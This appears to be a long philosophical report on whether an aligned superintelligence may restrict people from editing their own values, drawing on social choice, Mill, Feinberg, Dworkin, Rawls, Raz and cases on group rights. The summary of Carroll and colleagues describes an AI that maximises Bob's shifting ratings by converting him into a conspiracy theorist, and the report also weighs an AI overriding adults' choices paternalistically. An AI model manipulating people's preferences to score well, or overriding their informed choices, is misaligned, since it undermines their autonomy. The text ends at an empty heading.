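# Should an aligned superintelligence restrict human self-modification that changes values?

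## The question and the choices open to the AI

An aligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than any human or institution and reliably pursues the values its makers intended. No such system exists. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, but nobody has given one the power to decide what people may do to their own brains. Suppose a superintelligence has that power and acts for everybody, on some combination of everybody's values. Suppose also that people can edit their own minds to change what they value. May the system stop them in order to keep humanity's values coherent?

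Value aggregation means combining many people's values into one target for an AI to act on. Developers already do a crude version of this when they train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a scoring model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, the model has to combine their conflicting preferences into one set of scores, so it works as a voting rule. Given unlimited comparisons and a model free to give each answer any score, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, scores an answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival. This favours answers that nearly everyone can tolerate over answers that a narrower majority loves. A superintelligence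 acting for humanity would also need some such rule, and much more would depend on it.

### A target that moves

People's values changed long before anyone could edit them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways that preferences change. Sometimes a person only discovers what she wanted all along, and an AI can treat her informed preferences as a fixed target that was hard to identify at first. But her informed preferences can also change, in which case the changes in what she reports wanting don't reflect a fixed target.

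These are hard to tell apart from outside. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants whose moral judgments depended on fewer features of each case over successive sessions. They may have stopped considering every feature, and if so, an AI should stick with their earlier judgments. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later judgments the better guide.

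Editing would make such changes faster and larger, and it comes in three kinds. The first is pure cognitive enhancement, which raises mental abilities such as memory and reasoning without changing values. A woman whose implant only improves her memory may reach different conclusions because she now remembers the evidence, but she ultimately cares about the same things. The second kind changes values as a side effect. For example, the implant might also dull her attachment to the countryside she grew up in. The third kind changes values on purpose, as when someone pays a clinic to remove such an attachment. Moral enhancement, which alters motives or dispositions in order to make people act better, also belongs to this third kind.

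In this report, "value-changing self-modification" means any deliberate change to one's own brain, body or genes that alters what one ultimately cares about, whether or not that was the purpose. A rule that banned only intentional value changes would allow a faulty implant that changes values by accident, even though the implant shifts the aggregate of human values just as much. Banning every modification that shifts values would stop some people from improving their memories.

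### Ten people and a territory

An AI manages a territory shared by ten people. Each wants 50% of it left wild. The AI follows the average preference, so half stays wild. Then four of the ten edit themselves to want no wilderness, which lowers the average to 30%. The AI can respond in four ways.

| Response | Land left wild | The four | The six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow: adopt the changed values | 30% | Keep their edit; want 0, get 30 | Want 50, get 30 |
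| Freeze: keep the old target for everyone | 50% | Keep their edit; want 0, get 50 | Want 50, get 50 |
| Discount: give modified values less weight or none | 30% to 50% | Keep their edit; lose some or all of their say | Get between 30 and 50 |
| Restrict: prevent the edit | 50% | Lose the edit; still want 50, get 50 | Want 50, get 50 |

With discounting, each modified person counts for a fraction *w* of an unmodified one, and the wild share is 300 / (6 + 4*w*). That is 30 at full weight, 37.5 at half weight and 50 at zero weight.

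Discounting at zero weight and freezing leave the same amount of land wild until somebody changes their mind in the ordinary way. Suppose two of the six people hear a good argument and come to want 80. Discounting at zero weight now averages four fifties and two eighties, which gives 60. Freezing stays at 50 because it excludes the new values of the two who were persuaded as well as those of the four who edited their brains.

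That cost is real, and it grows over time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that alignment to a snapshot of preferences can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a related problem, in which people's circumstances drift steadily while their AI assistants keep a running record of their values. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, the gap between the person's values and the record settles at the speed of drift divided by the rate at which the assistant updates. A frozen target has an update rate of zero, so the gap would widen for as long as circumstances kept drifting.

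In the same model, the assistant also pulls its user's values back towards the record. At the default settings, those values end up 40 steps' worth of drift behind circumstances, compared with 20 without the pull. The model assumes that some set of values fits each set of circumstances best. Someone who thinks wilderness matters whatever the circumstances would reject that assumption, and for them the lag might not be a loss.

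Following also has a problem, even with one person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the standard mathematical model of an AI that chooses actions step by step to earn reward, but let the human's reward function change along the way. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy material and rates his first exposure at minus 100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at plus 100. Adding up Bob's ratings as he gives them amounts to following, and an AI that does this will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

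An AI that keeps acting on Bob's initial ratings, which amounts to freezing, leaves him alone if he started out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it pushes him back into those beliefs whenever he recovers. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which ratings should count. Each one either risks influencing people in ways they would not want or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings.

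How well the land matches what people end up wanting is a questionable test, because an AI can score well on it by controlling what people want. Restriction gets a perfect score this way, the best of any option. All ten people want 50 and get it, whereas freezing delivers the same land to four people who dislike it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from the path a person's values would have taken had the AI done nothing. By that definition, blocking an edit that the four would otherwise have made is influence, just as converting Bob is.

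The table also shows that freezing, or discounting at zero weight, keeps the land at 50% even if the four edit themselves as they please. The AI can therefore protect the target without restricting anyone, so a case for restriction needs some further reason.

### What the further reason might be

One possible reason to interfere is the good of the four themselves. They may come to regret the edit, or it may leave them worse off and unable to recognize that they are. Interfering for this reason is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the interferer acts only because they believe the act will promote that person's welfare, interests, values or good.

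Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is not informed and voluntary. If one of the four wrongly thinks the edit is reversible, a soft paternalist may hold her back long enough to tell her. A hard paternalist would stop her even if she knew everything relevant and still wanted to go ahead. The encyclopedia also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends, and a ban on changing one's values interferes with ends. Such a ban could be justified on the grounds that the four have chosen a poor way to get what they want only if the edit would defeat an aim they already have.

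A second possible reason for restriction is harm to others. In the example, the six lose 20 points of wilderness only because the AI follows the new values, which it could decline to do. The four might still do harm themselves, such as by burning the forest down, but a rule against burning forests deals with that and applies equally to people who have never edited their values. Restriction has an advantage where a rule about conduct would come too late, as with someone who removes every reluctance to kill and has the means to kill thousands, or where edited values would outcompete unedited ones over generations.

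A more interesting argument concerns fairness in aggregating preferences. Suppose nine people want 50 and a tenth wants 30, so the average is 48. If the tenth person edits herself to want 0, the average falls to 45, closer to what she wanted before the edit. People already do something similar by misreporting their preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a case where one evaluator, who believes the right rating is 3, misreports and lowers the average from 5 to 4. A superintelligence might detect a false report, but it could not object to the edit as false, because the edited person really does want what she says she wants.

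The obvious fix is to use the median, which is the middle value when all ten are in order. The median stays at 50 after four people move to 0. If a fifth person moves, the two middle values are 0 and 50, and the AI needs a tie-breaking rule. If a sixth moves, the median drops to 0. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that, on a single issue, nobody can pull the median toward the value they prefer by misreporting.

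Taking the median on each issue separately can give inconsistent results when the issues are linked. In one example, three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers and total output. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the median output per worker (106 thousand euros) times the median number of workers (26 million) is 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. Land left wild, food grown and the number of people fed are linked in much the same way.

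Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues are linked, no rule for combining people's views can rule out manipulation and also meet four modest demands. The rule must accept any consistent individual views, produce consistent collective ones, treat people alike and stay neutral between two views that divide the group. People who edited their values could exploit the same openings as people who misreport their views, so no choice of rule will remove all unfairness of this kind.

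Discounting edited preferences could reduce it further, but would be less fair. A person who grew up wanting no wilderness would count fully, while someone who edited herself into the same view would count for less. It isn't obvious whether this is worse than forbidding the edit, since the discounted person at least keeps control of her own mind.

The last possible reason for a restriction is that coherence among humanity's values is good in itself, even if nobody is worse off without it. This reasoning has the same form as legal moralism, the view that the law may prohibit an activity because it is wrong or degrading, even if it harms no one, including those who take part. Anyone who gives this reason must explain why agreement is worth having when the AI has produced it by preventing disagreement.

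Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the best-known use of the idea, offers little help. It is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Where those wishes fail to converge, the AI should leave the matter alone, according to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Leaving the matter alone is easier with pizza toppings, Arbital's example, than with a territory that somebody has to manage.

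### Two separate tests

Paternalism is a fault in the reason for a rule, whereas legitimacy is the ruler's right to rule, which is different from ruling well. An AI might manage the territory better than any parliament and still have no right to tell the ten what to do. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (2012) objects to treating a state's justification and its legitimacy as if one argument could establish both.

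"Legitimate" has another use in this literature, which can cause confusion. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, it describes how a person's values changed, for example by reflection rather than manipulation. The paper argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. An AI could classify every change correctly in this sense and still lack the authority to act on its classifications.

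A rule can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the AI forbids the edit only to spare the six the loss of their wilderness, and nobody gave it power over such matters. The rule is illegitimate, but it isn't paternalistic because it isn't meant to benefit the four. Now suppose all ten accept a fair constitution that lets a majority pass laws on medical procedures. Six vote to ban value editing because they are sure the other four would regret it, though the four understand the risks and still want to go ahead. On most accounts of majority rule, the six had the right to pass the law, even though it is hard paternalism.

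## Liberal limits on interference with private choices, from Mill to political liberalism

Liberal philosophers have argued for more than 150 years about when a government may stop an adult from making a choice that mainly affects herself. The classic works discuss slavery contracts, addictive drugs and suicide, which raise some of the same difficulties as editing one's values, a subject those works don't discuss.

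In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a ..." he wrote. Others may reason or plead with him, but may not force him. By this standard, the four people who want to stop caring about wilderness may go ahead, even if everyone else is sure the choice is a mistake.

The principle does apply to some edits. Mill thought drunkenness was normally none of the law's business, but he would have had the law punish a man for getting drunk again if he had once committed violence while drunk. An AI could reason the same way about someone with a record of violence who wants to become more aggressive. Mill would also have forced an idle father to work to support his children, so an AI could hold a father to that duty after he had edited away his love for them.

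Mill preferred precautions to bans for products with both good and bad uses. He thought the law could require poison sellers to label it and record who bought it and why. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make poison sometimes impossible to get and always expensive. He also thought that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain differed from banning it only in degree. He would have objected to an AI that allowed value editing but deliberately priced most people out of it.

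### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill accepted one exception to the principle that society should leave people's voluntary choices alone. He held that a person's agreement to become a slave should have no legal force, because "it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Society normally leaves voluntary choices alone out of respect for liberty, and a person's choice is evidence that what he chooses is at least bearable to him. But a slave gives up all his later choices, so the fact that he stays is no evidence that he wants to.

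Some edits fit this reasoning. Suppose a woman has a clinic make her permanently obedient to a guru and unable to doubt him. She would stay however badly he treated her, so her staying is no evidence that the life suits her. She is worse off than a slave in one respect, because a slave can still wish to be free.

Slavery is a special case because it takes away a person's ability to choose and reconsider, which most value changes leave intact. The four want different things than they did before, but they can still walk in the woods, listen to the six, change their minds and go back to the clinic. A man who edits himself to enjoy his job can still notice that it pays too little and leave.

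Mill's exception is also milder than a ban. Joel Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, notes that a person who wants to live as somebody's slave can do so without a contract. Courts just won't hold him there if he changes his mind. But an edit needs no court to enforce it. The AI would come closest to Mill's rule by treating any promise never to reverse an edit as void and keeping reversal available to anyone who asks. That would protect everyone who is still able to ask, but not the guru's follower. To protect her, the AI would have to stop the operation itself, which restricts her more than Mill's rule restricts the would-be slave.

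Feinberg shows that if the exception became a general duty to preserve people's future freedom, the law would have to forbid every suicide, because death ends all of a person's freedom. It would also have to forbid cigarettes and fried food, because they shorten lives. A similar rule for editing values would stop a man from making himself content with life in a monastery, since he would end up using fewer of his options. Mill said that his reasons for the exception applied well beyond slavery, but that the necessities of life limit them everywhere.

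Mill made a second exception in *Principles of Political Economy*, which seems to give stronger grounds for restricting value editing. In a passage that Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism* (1972), Mill wrote that people are the best judges of their own interests when they judge from experience, but not when they decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. Nobody has experience of living with values she doesn't yet hold. But Mill objected to decisions that people make before experience and cannot reverse after it. An edit that wears off after a month unless the person renews it would mostly avoid this objection, although she would decide whether to renew it while holding the new values.

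### Insurance against one's own decisions

Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in *On Liberty*. The first is that when society overrules people for their own good, it usually gets things wrong and does more harm than it prevents. This can only support a presumption against paternalism, because interference will sometimes prevent more harm than it does, and for a superintelligence that might happen quite often. The second is that coercing an adult for his own good denies his status as an independent person, however well it turns out for him. Gerald Dworkin considers the second argument stronger, but thinks it permits more paternalism than Mill allowed, since restricting a choice can sometimes preserve a person's ability to make later ones.

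To find the limits, he asks what fully rational people would agree to in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed. He compares such an agreement to an insurance policy. It would cover decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, decisions people make under extreme pressure, and dangers people don't properly appreciate. He thinks these rational people would reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept a compulsory waiting period. He also imagines a board made up of a psychologist and a member the applicant picks. The board would have to meet the applicant, but the applicant would not need its approval.

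An AI could run a similar board for value editing, and Gerald Dworkin adds two safeguards that would constrain it. The authorities must carry a heavy burden of proof about the harm, and they must use any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even at great expense. The second safeguard requires more of a richer and more capable ruler. If a superintelligence could develop a reversible version of a permanent edit, it would have to do that before it considered a ban.

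Gerald Dworkin's hardest case is a man who knows the accident statistics but still won't wear a seat belt because he finds fastening it such a nuisance. Dworkin is inclined to think that a person can give his own values the wrong weights, partly because this man would admit after a serious crash that the nuisance hadn't been so bad. But he concedes that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values rather than facts, and disputes over value editing will usually be about values. The crash is also a poor comparison for value editing, because a person whose edit has worked will tend to approve of it afterward.

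An AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition might say it is only doing what the woman at the clinic really wants, since she would refuse the edit if she knew more and thought faster. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Nir Ben-Moshe distinguishes internal paternalism, which treats a person as mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, from external paternalism, which uses a standard from outside it. The internal standard can include her ideal self, so the AI's answer would make its restriction internal. That is probably an improvement, but she still objects. Gerald Dworkin considers older theories that appealed to a person's "real will" in this way, and he sees no advantage in disguising their interference with liberty.

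### Feinberg's test and three edits

Feinberg rejects hard paternalism in criminal law and accepts only the soft kind, which he illustrates with an example of Mill's. If an official sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him, the official may seize him, because the man presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man turns out to know about the danger and wants to cross anyway, the official must let him.

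A choice can fall short of voluntary because the person is incompetent, coerced, manipulated or misinformed, or because rage, exhaustion or drink has temporarily clouded her judgment. Few choices are free of all these defects, so Feinberg asks whether a choice is "voluntary enough", and he raises the standard as the possible harm becomes more serious, more likely or harder to undo. He does not ask whether the choice is wise, and he counts even a bad reason as some evidence that the choice is the person's own.

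This standard is hard to apply to values, because it gets stricter as the harm grows and it isn't clear that a change of values is a harm. For Feinberg, harming someone means setting back his interests, and becoming a worse person doesn't necessarily do that. An edit that made a man callous would harm him only if he already had an interest in having a good character. So the standard would be strict for someone who wants to be kind and is about to make himself callous by mistake, but lax for someone who never cared about being kind.

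Suppose a man's wife leaves him, and at midnight he asks a clinic to remove his capacity for romantic love. Because he is distraught and the change is large and permanent, the AI may send him home. It may not make him prove his sanity, since Feinberg wants an inquiry to establish the facts without putting the burden of proof on the person detained. If he comes back calm after a month and still wants the edit, his original impulsiveness no longer counts against him.

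Strong feeling doesn't always disqualify a choice, though. Feinberg observes that a headache may make someone's consent to a complicated contract less than voluntary, but nobody would say that about his decision to take an aspirin. Likewise, if a grieving man wanted a mild edit to make his grief bearable, the AI couldn't dismiss the request merely because he was grieving.

A woman wants a procedure that would make her stop caring about professional success, so that she can be content with a quieter life. She has read the research, tried a temporary version and talked to people who had the procedure years ago. Feinberg sets a similar standard for a man who wants to start taking heroin, in an imagined world where it is legal and he can afford a lifetime's supply. Knowing the statistics might not be enough, so meeting advanced addicts could help him. If he takes all this in and doesn't waver,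 Feinberg counts his choice as voluntary. The woman meets this standard more easily than he does.

A person can choose a value-changing edit voluntarily even if most people who have had it regret it. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, gives the example of young adults who take up smoking for the image, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. Foreseeable regret doesn't make a present choice less voluntary, so Feinberg's position gives no reason to stop them.

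Arneson thinks this is a reason to reject Feinberg's position. He argues that rights protect interests, and that an interference may barely affect a person's interest in running her own life while saving her from something terrible. He calls refusing to interfere even then "fanaticism". His argument is persuasive for small interferences, such as making the woman wait another week when the AI can foresee decades of misery, but less so for a ban on an edit around which she plans to build the rest of her life. It also doesn't support interfering to protect the coherence of humanity's values, because the benefit Arneson weighs against her liberty is her own.

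A man asks a clinic to make him stop caring about his old friends and to ensure he never regrets it. For Feinberg, asking never to regret the change doesn't make the man's choice to change any less voluntary. In Feinberg's own example, a heroin user will never change his mind once he is addicted, and Feinberg still lets him proceed. But removing regret makes the edit harder to undo, because a man without regrets won't ask for his old attachments back, so the AI should apply a stricter standard.

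It also damages the evidence available to everyone else. If all the clinic's former customers have had their regret removed, the next customer can learn very little from their satisfaction about whether the edit was good for them. A person could then do everything the woman in the last example did and still not be well informed. An AI could insist that some people try the edit without the second procedure, or that the clinic at least tell customers why its satisfaction figures are so high.

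Removing regret is still different from removing the ability to reconsider. The man with no regrets could learn that an old friend is ill, think it over and decide to visit. The guru's follower couldn't do anything similar. Feinberg, unlike Mill, thinks a person may in principle give up even this much freedom, because otherwise she would lack full authority over her own life. He still defends the law against slavery contracts, partly because tests of voluntariness are unreliable. He suggests it is better to refuse a hundred people who really want to be slaves than to let one person become a slave by mistake. Gerald Dworkin had taken the opposite view of paternalistic laws in general: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty."

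Feinberg's ratio makes sense for a court that has to rely on psychiatrists who disagree. A superintelligence could presumably tell much more accurately whether a choice was voluntary. The more accurate it was, the harder a blanket ban would be to justify, because it could judge each case separately. But it would have to examine people's minds very closely, which many might find more objectionable than the ban.

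### Can coherence be a neutral aim?

An AI could avoid the charge of paternalism by granting that the man at the clinic is free to ruin his own life, but objecting that his edit would make humanity's values less coherent. Many liberal philosophers have argued that governments should be neutral between conceptions of the good life, which would limit which reasons of this kind a government may act on.

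Liberals who defend state neutrality do so for different reasons. Ronald Dworkin argued in his 1978 essay "Liberalism" that citizens disagree about what makes a life good, so a government that prefers one answer fails to treat them as equals. Charles Larmore bases neutrality on respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), he thinks that people can act on reasons, and that respecting them means coercing them only on principles that are just as justifiable to them as to everyone else. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded in 2005), starts from the fact that modern democracies contain irreconcilable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, and he treats this as permanent.

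A policy can be neutral in its aim, its justification or its effect. Suppose an AI bans value editing because the procedure spreads a dangerous infection. The ban is neutral in aim because it isn't meant to promote any way of life, and neutral in justification because people of every outlook can accept the reason for it. But its effect is uneven, since a woman who is happy with her values loses nothing while one who longs to be rid of her envy loses a great deal. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory but thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because any set of institutions will lead some ways of life to spread and others to fade.

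A policy can also have a neutral justification but a non-neutral aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a state that promotes one religion to keep the peace. Peace is a neutral reason, but the state is still trying to make one religion more popular. An AI that kept the peace by making sure today's majority values stayed in the majority would similarly be trying to favor those values.

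Promoting coherence can favour the larger group, even though coherence itself doesn't favour any particular value. Suppose five people want the whole territory left wild and five want none of it wild. If either group edited itself to agree with the other, the ten would have coherent values. But if one person switched sides, making the split six to four, an AI that cared only about coherence would welcome edits that brought people into the six and block edits that took people out. Whether a woman could change her values would depend on how many of her neighbours already held the new ones. This would be hard to justify to her as well as to the six, unless she cared about agreement as much as they did.

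The AI could treat everybody alike by banning all value edits. This would protect continuity rather than coherence, since in the original case it would preserve a five-to-five split. A neutral argument for continuity is that people, including those who dislike their own values, plan careers, marriages and towns on the assumption that those around them won't change overnight. But religious conversions and political movements also upset such plans, and liberals don't think a government may forbid them for that reason. The AI could also keep its own policies steady by freezing the target, which would leave everyone free to edit their values.

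Rawls would question whether coherent values are necessary at all. In *Justice As Fairness* (1985), he argued that a democracy's shared conception of justice should be as independent as possible of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines. On this view, people have to accept fair rules for living together but can disagree about almost everything else. A Rawlsian might worry if many people edited away their willingness to follow fair rules, but would have no such worry about someone who edited away her love of wilderness or acquired a religion.

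Mill had a more direct objection to making people alike. He wanted the state to require that children be educated but not to provide most of the education itself, because he thought general state education would mould people into copies of one another and establish "a despotism over the mind". He also thought a government would be more dangerous in control of everything the more efficient it was. A superintelligence that prevented people's values from diverging would combine both dangers.

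### Does permission favour the restless?

Permitting every edit isn't neutral in effect either. People who like change will make more use of the freedom, and ambitious people may use it to get ahead. If employers come to prefer workers who have edited away their wish for free weekends, workers who keep that wish will lose out. Critics have similarly charged that liberalism as a whole is arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism, and Rawls replied to that charge in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988).

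If no policy is neutral in effect, this complaint alone can't settle whether to restrict self-modification. But a ban entirely prevents discontented people from changing their values, whereas permission lets contented people keep theirs, though they may be worse off for doing so.

The burden could be heavy enough to make this a weak defence, but a government can reduce it without banning edits. Gerald Dworkin discusses a law limiting the working week to forty hours. Each employee might gain by working longer if the others didn't, yet all of them might prefer that nobody did. The law isn't paternalistic towards them, because it carries out their own judgment of their interests. He sees laws against duelling similarly, because they spare people who would rather not fight from having to prove their courage.

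A rule against employers demanding or rewarding edits would work like the duelling law, restricting what employers may do without limiting people's control of their own minds. The forty-hour argument can't easily justify a complete ban on editing, because some people would want an edit for its own sake even if nobody else had one. The AI might also limit advertising by clinics. Mill considered a similar argument for closing public gambling houses while leaving gamblers free, which was that the owners profit from encouraging the habit. He saw considerable force in it but declined to say whether it was enough to justify closing them.

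### Raz's alternative and Quong's reply

Not all liberals accept neutrality. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) combines liberalism with perfectionism, the view that the state should promote good lives, as Steven Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. For Raz, a person is autonomous if she has the necessary mental abilities, enough worthwhile options and independence from other people's control. Autonomy makes her life better only if she uses it to pursue something worthwhile, so she gains nothing when the state supports worthless options. He also thought strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture".

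Raz was still wary of coercion, because it violates the autonomy of the people coerced. His version of the harm principle, unlike Mill's, also covers harm that people do to themselves. An AI that followed him could subsidize edits that made people more patient or curious, refuse to provide degrading ones, and probably prevent the guru's follower from destroying her ability to choose. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends a moderate perfectionism along similar lines and argues that the coercion it relies on is indirect and morally justifiable.

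Raz offers little support for keeping humanity's values coherent, however. He believed that many good ways of life are incompatible with one another, and that reason often can't rank them. A principle of Wall's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows naturally from this. It holds that when a society contains several ideals that cannot be ranked, a state that promotes the good should support them even-handedly. A perfectionist AI might object if all ten people edited themselves to want nothing but sedation, but it would not object if they took up ten different worthwhile lives.

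The usual worry about perfectionism is that officials don't know which lives are worthwhile. A superintelligence might know, or at least be much better at finding out. Perfectionists can also say that a state respects people's reason when it favours a sound ideal and honestly explains why. This is a good defence of an AI that explains to a woman why her edit is a mistake, but a weaker one if the AI then prevents the edit when she still disagrees.

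Jonathan Quong's objection in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) would apply even if the AI were right. He defines paternalism as trying to improve some part of another person's life because one doubts her ability to manage it well herself. This covers more than force, so Quong thinks perfectionist subsidies are usually paternalistic too. If an AI gives people vouchers for edits it approves of, when it could have given them the money, it presumably expects them to spend the money badly. Quong regards such treatment as at least presumptively wrong because it denies people's standing as free and equal citizens who can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. People have this standing if they possess that ability to a sufficient degree, even if someone else is wiser.

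This is the most direct answer to an AI that restricts people because it knows better, but it may not fully apply to a superintelligence. Quong is concerned with how citizens treat each other as equals, and the AI is not obviously anybody's equal. Perhaps it acts for the other citizens, in which case they are the ones looking down on the person they restrict. But a person might feel less insulted by a system that is wiser than everyone than by neighbours who only think they are wiser than she is. The guru's follower is also a hard case for Quong. She has the standing of a free and equal citizen when she walks into the clinic, which is a reason not to stop her, but she wants to remove the ability that standing depends on.

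## Group rights and the right to leave, 1970 to 2014

Liberal theories of state power mostly concern a government and a single citizen. But many people live under the rules of a religious or ethnic community that wants to stay as it is, and courts have had to decide what the community may do to members who change. If a superintelligence banned value editing to preserve humanity's coherence, it would be treating the whole species as such a community.

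### Two communities in court

The Hutterites are a Christian group who farm in colonies and own no private property. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled members who had joined another church. The expelled members sued for a share of the property they had spent years helping to build. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. Justice Ritchie wrote for the majority that the colony was an arm of the church and its members had no right to its profits.

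The Court of Appeal's *Reverend Joseph K. Wipf v. The Queen* (1975) describes the terms of membership at similar colonies in Alberta. Members handed over everything they owned and worked without wages in return for food, clothing, lodging and care. If they left or the colony expelled them, they lost all claim to the property, including whatever they had brought. The court applied *Hofer* and held that members owed income tax only on the value of their keep, since the profits had never belonged to them.

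Justice Pigeon dissented in *Hofer*. He argued, as Will Kymlicka's *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance* (1996) recounts, that freedom of religion includes the freedom to give up a religion, so a church can't make rules that take that freedom away. He thought that what a Hutterite would lose by leaving made it "as nearly impossible as can be" to reject the colony's teachings. The people who sued had belonged to the colony from birth and had never owned anything they could use to start a life elsewhere, which weakens the reply that they had accepted its terms.

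Canadian courts later required fair procedure. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a Hutterite colony's expulsion of members because the colony hadn't given them proper notice that they might be expelled. The ruling didn't help anyone who received notice and then lost everything.

The American case concerned the Amish, another Christian group, who avoid much modern technology and usually end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three Amish fathers refused to enrol their children at the public high school in New Glarus, and the state prosecuted them. The fathers won in Wisconsin's highest court, which relied on the US Constitution's protection of religious freedom rather than on state law, according to Ensign's *Religion in the World* (1971).

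The US Supreme Court agreed with the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Burger reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish children already received, and would endanger a way of life that had lasted for centuries. Citizendium's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* lists seven participating justices, of whom only William Douglas dissented, and only in part.

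Justice Douglas thought the children's own wishes should decide the matter. Frieda Yoder had testified that she shared her father's beliefs, but the other two fathers' children had not testified, and he wanted the courts to hear from them. *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* (Foster 2009) quotes his complaint that earlier opinions were full of talk about parents' power, though children had constitutional interests of their own. *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)* (Morgan 1986) reports Justice Stewart's reply that nothing in the record showed that the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. This reply is weak because the trial court had heard from only one of the children. Justice White voted with the majority, but noted that many Amish children leave the community as adults and have to make a living outside it.

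### Children who did not choose

Joel Feinberg developed a view close to Douglas's in his essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He argued that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. A six-year-old girl can't yet exercise a right to choose her career, but her parents can violate it now by raising her to be fit for only one. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder* as a test case for this right.

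The right is hard to define. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that Amish parents want their children to live by Amish values of their own accord, and that a grown child who did so would in one sense be running her own life. Feinberg must therefore require that she also had access to other options, not only that she endorses her values. But counting options isn't neutral either, because an Amish upbringing closes off medicine and engineering, while a suburban childhood makes it very hard to become Amish.

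Value editing would make endorsement an even weaker test. A community that edited its children to love farming would always pass, because they would all grow up endorsing farming. Amish parents can only teach their children and keep them away from other influences, without being sure of the result. An AI that followed Feinberg would forbid parents to use editing to decide what their children will want as adults, whether the parents hoped for devout farmers or ambitious engineers. Mill's objection to paternalism wouldn't apply to this restriction, since he applied his principle only to adults.

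The rule would need exceptions. Treating a phobia that keeps a boy indoors may change what he cares about, but it leaves him with more options. According to *Feinberg Mills and the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, opponents of cloning and genetic engineering often invoke the right to an open future, although how such interventions would threaten it is much disputed. Edits to a living child's values raise an easier question than genetic changes before birth, because most edits can wait until the child is old enough to decide.

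### Protection from outsiders and power over members

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of special rights that a group may claim. External protections shield the group from the larger society's decisions, for example through land claims, language rights, guaranteed seats in parliament or vetoes over some policies. Internal restrictions limit the liberty of the group's own members in order to preserve its way of life. Kymlicka mentions the Pueblo, an American Indian people whose government denied housing benefits to members who had converted to Protestantism.

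Will Kymlicka thinks liberals can support external protections for a vulnerable minority, but that internal restrictions generally conflict with liberal principles. Some measures are both, such as the Amish exemption from Wisconsin's school attendance law, which protects parents from the state but also lets them keep their children from learning about other ways of life.

His largest example is the Ottoman Empire, which for about five centuries let Greek Orthodox, Armenian Orthodox and Jewish communities govern themselves under their own religious leaders and laws. These communities, known as millets, lived alongside the ruling Muslims in reasonable peace. But the empire's communities did not generally tolerate dissent among their members, and it was a crime for Muslims to abandon their faith. So groups can tolerate one another without any of them tolerating individuals. Anyone who wants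 individuals to be free to change their religion or their values needs an argument other than keeping the peace.

Kymlicka argues that people can be mistaken about what is worth wanting, and so have an interest in being able to examine and revise their aims. He doesn't conclude that liberals should force every community to allow this. In his view, whether outsiders may intervene depends on how severe the violations are, how far the members agree with the restrictions, whether dissenters can leave, and what treaties or promises the state has made. In many cases he would rely on negotiation and on support for reformers inside the group.

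### Can humanity claim a right to keep its character?

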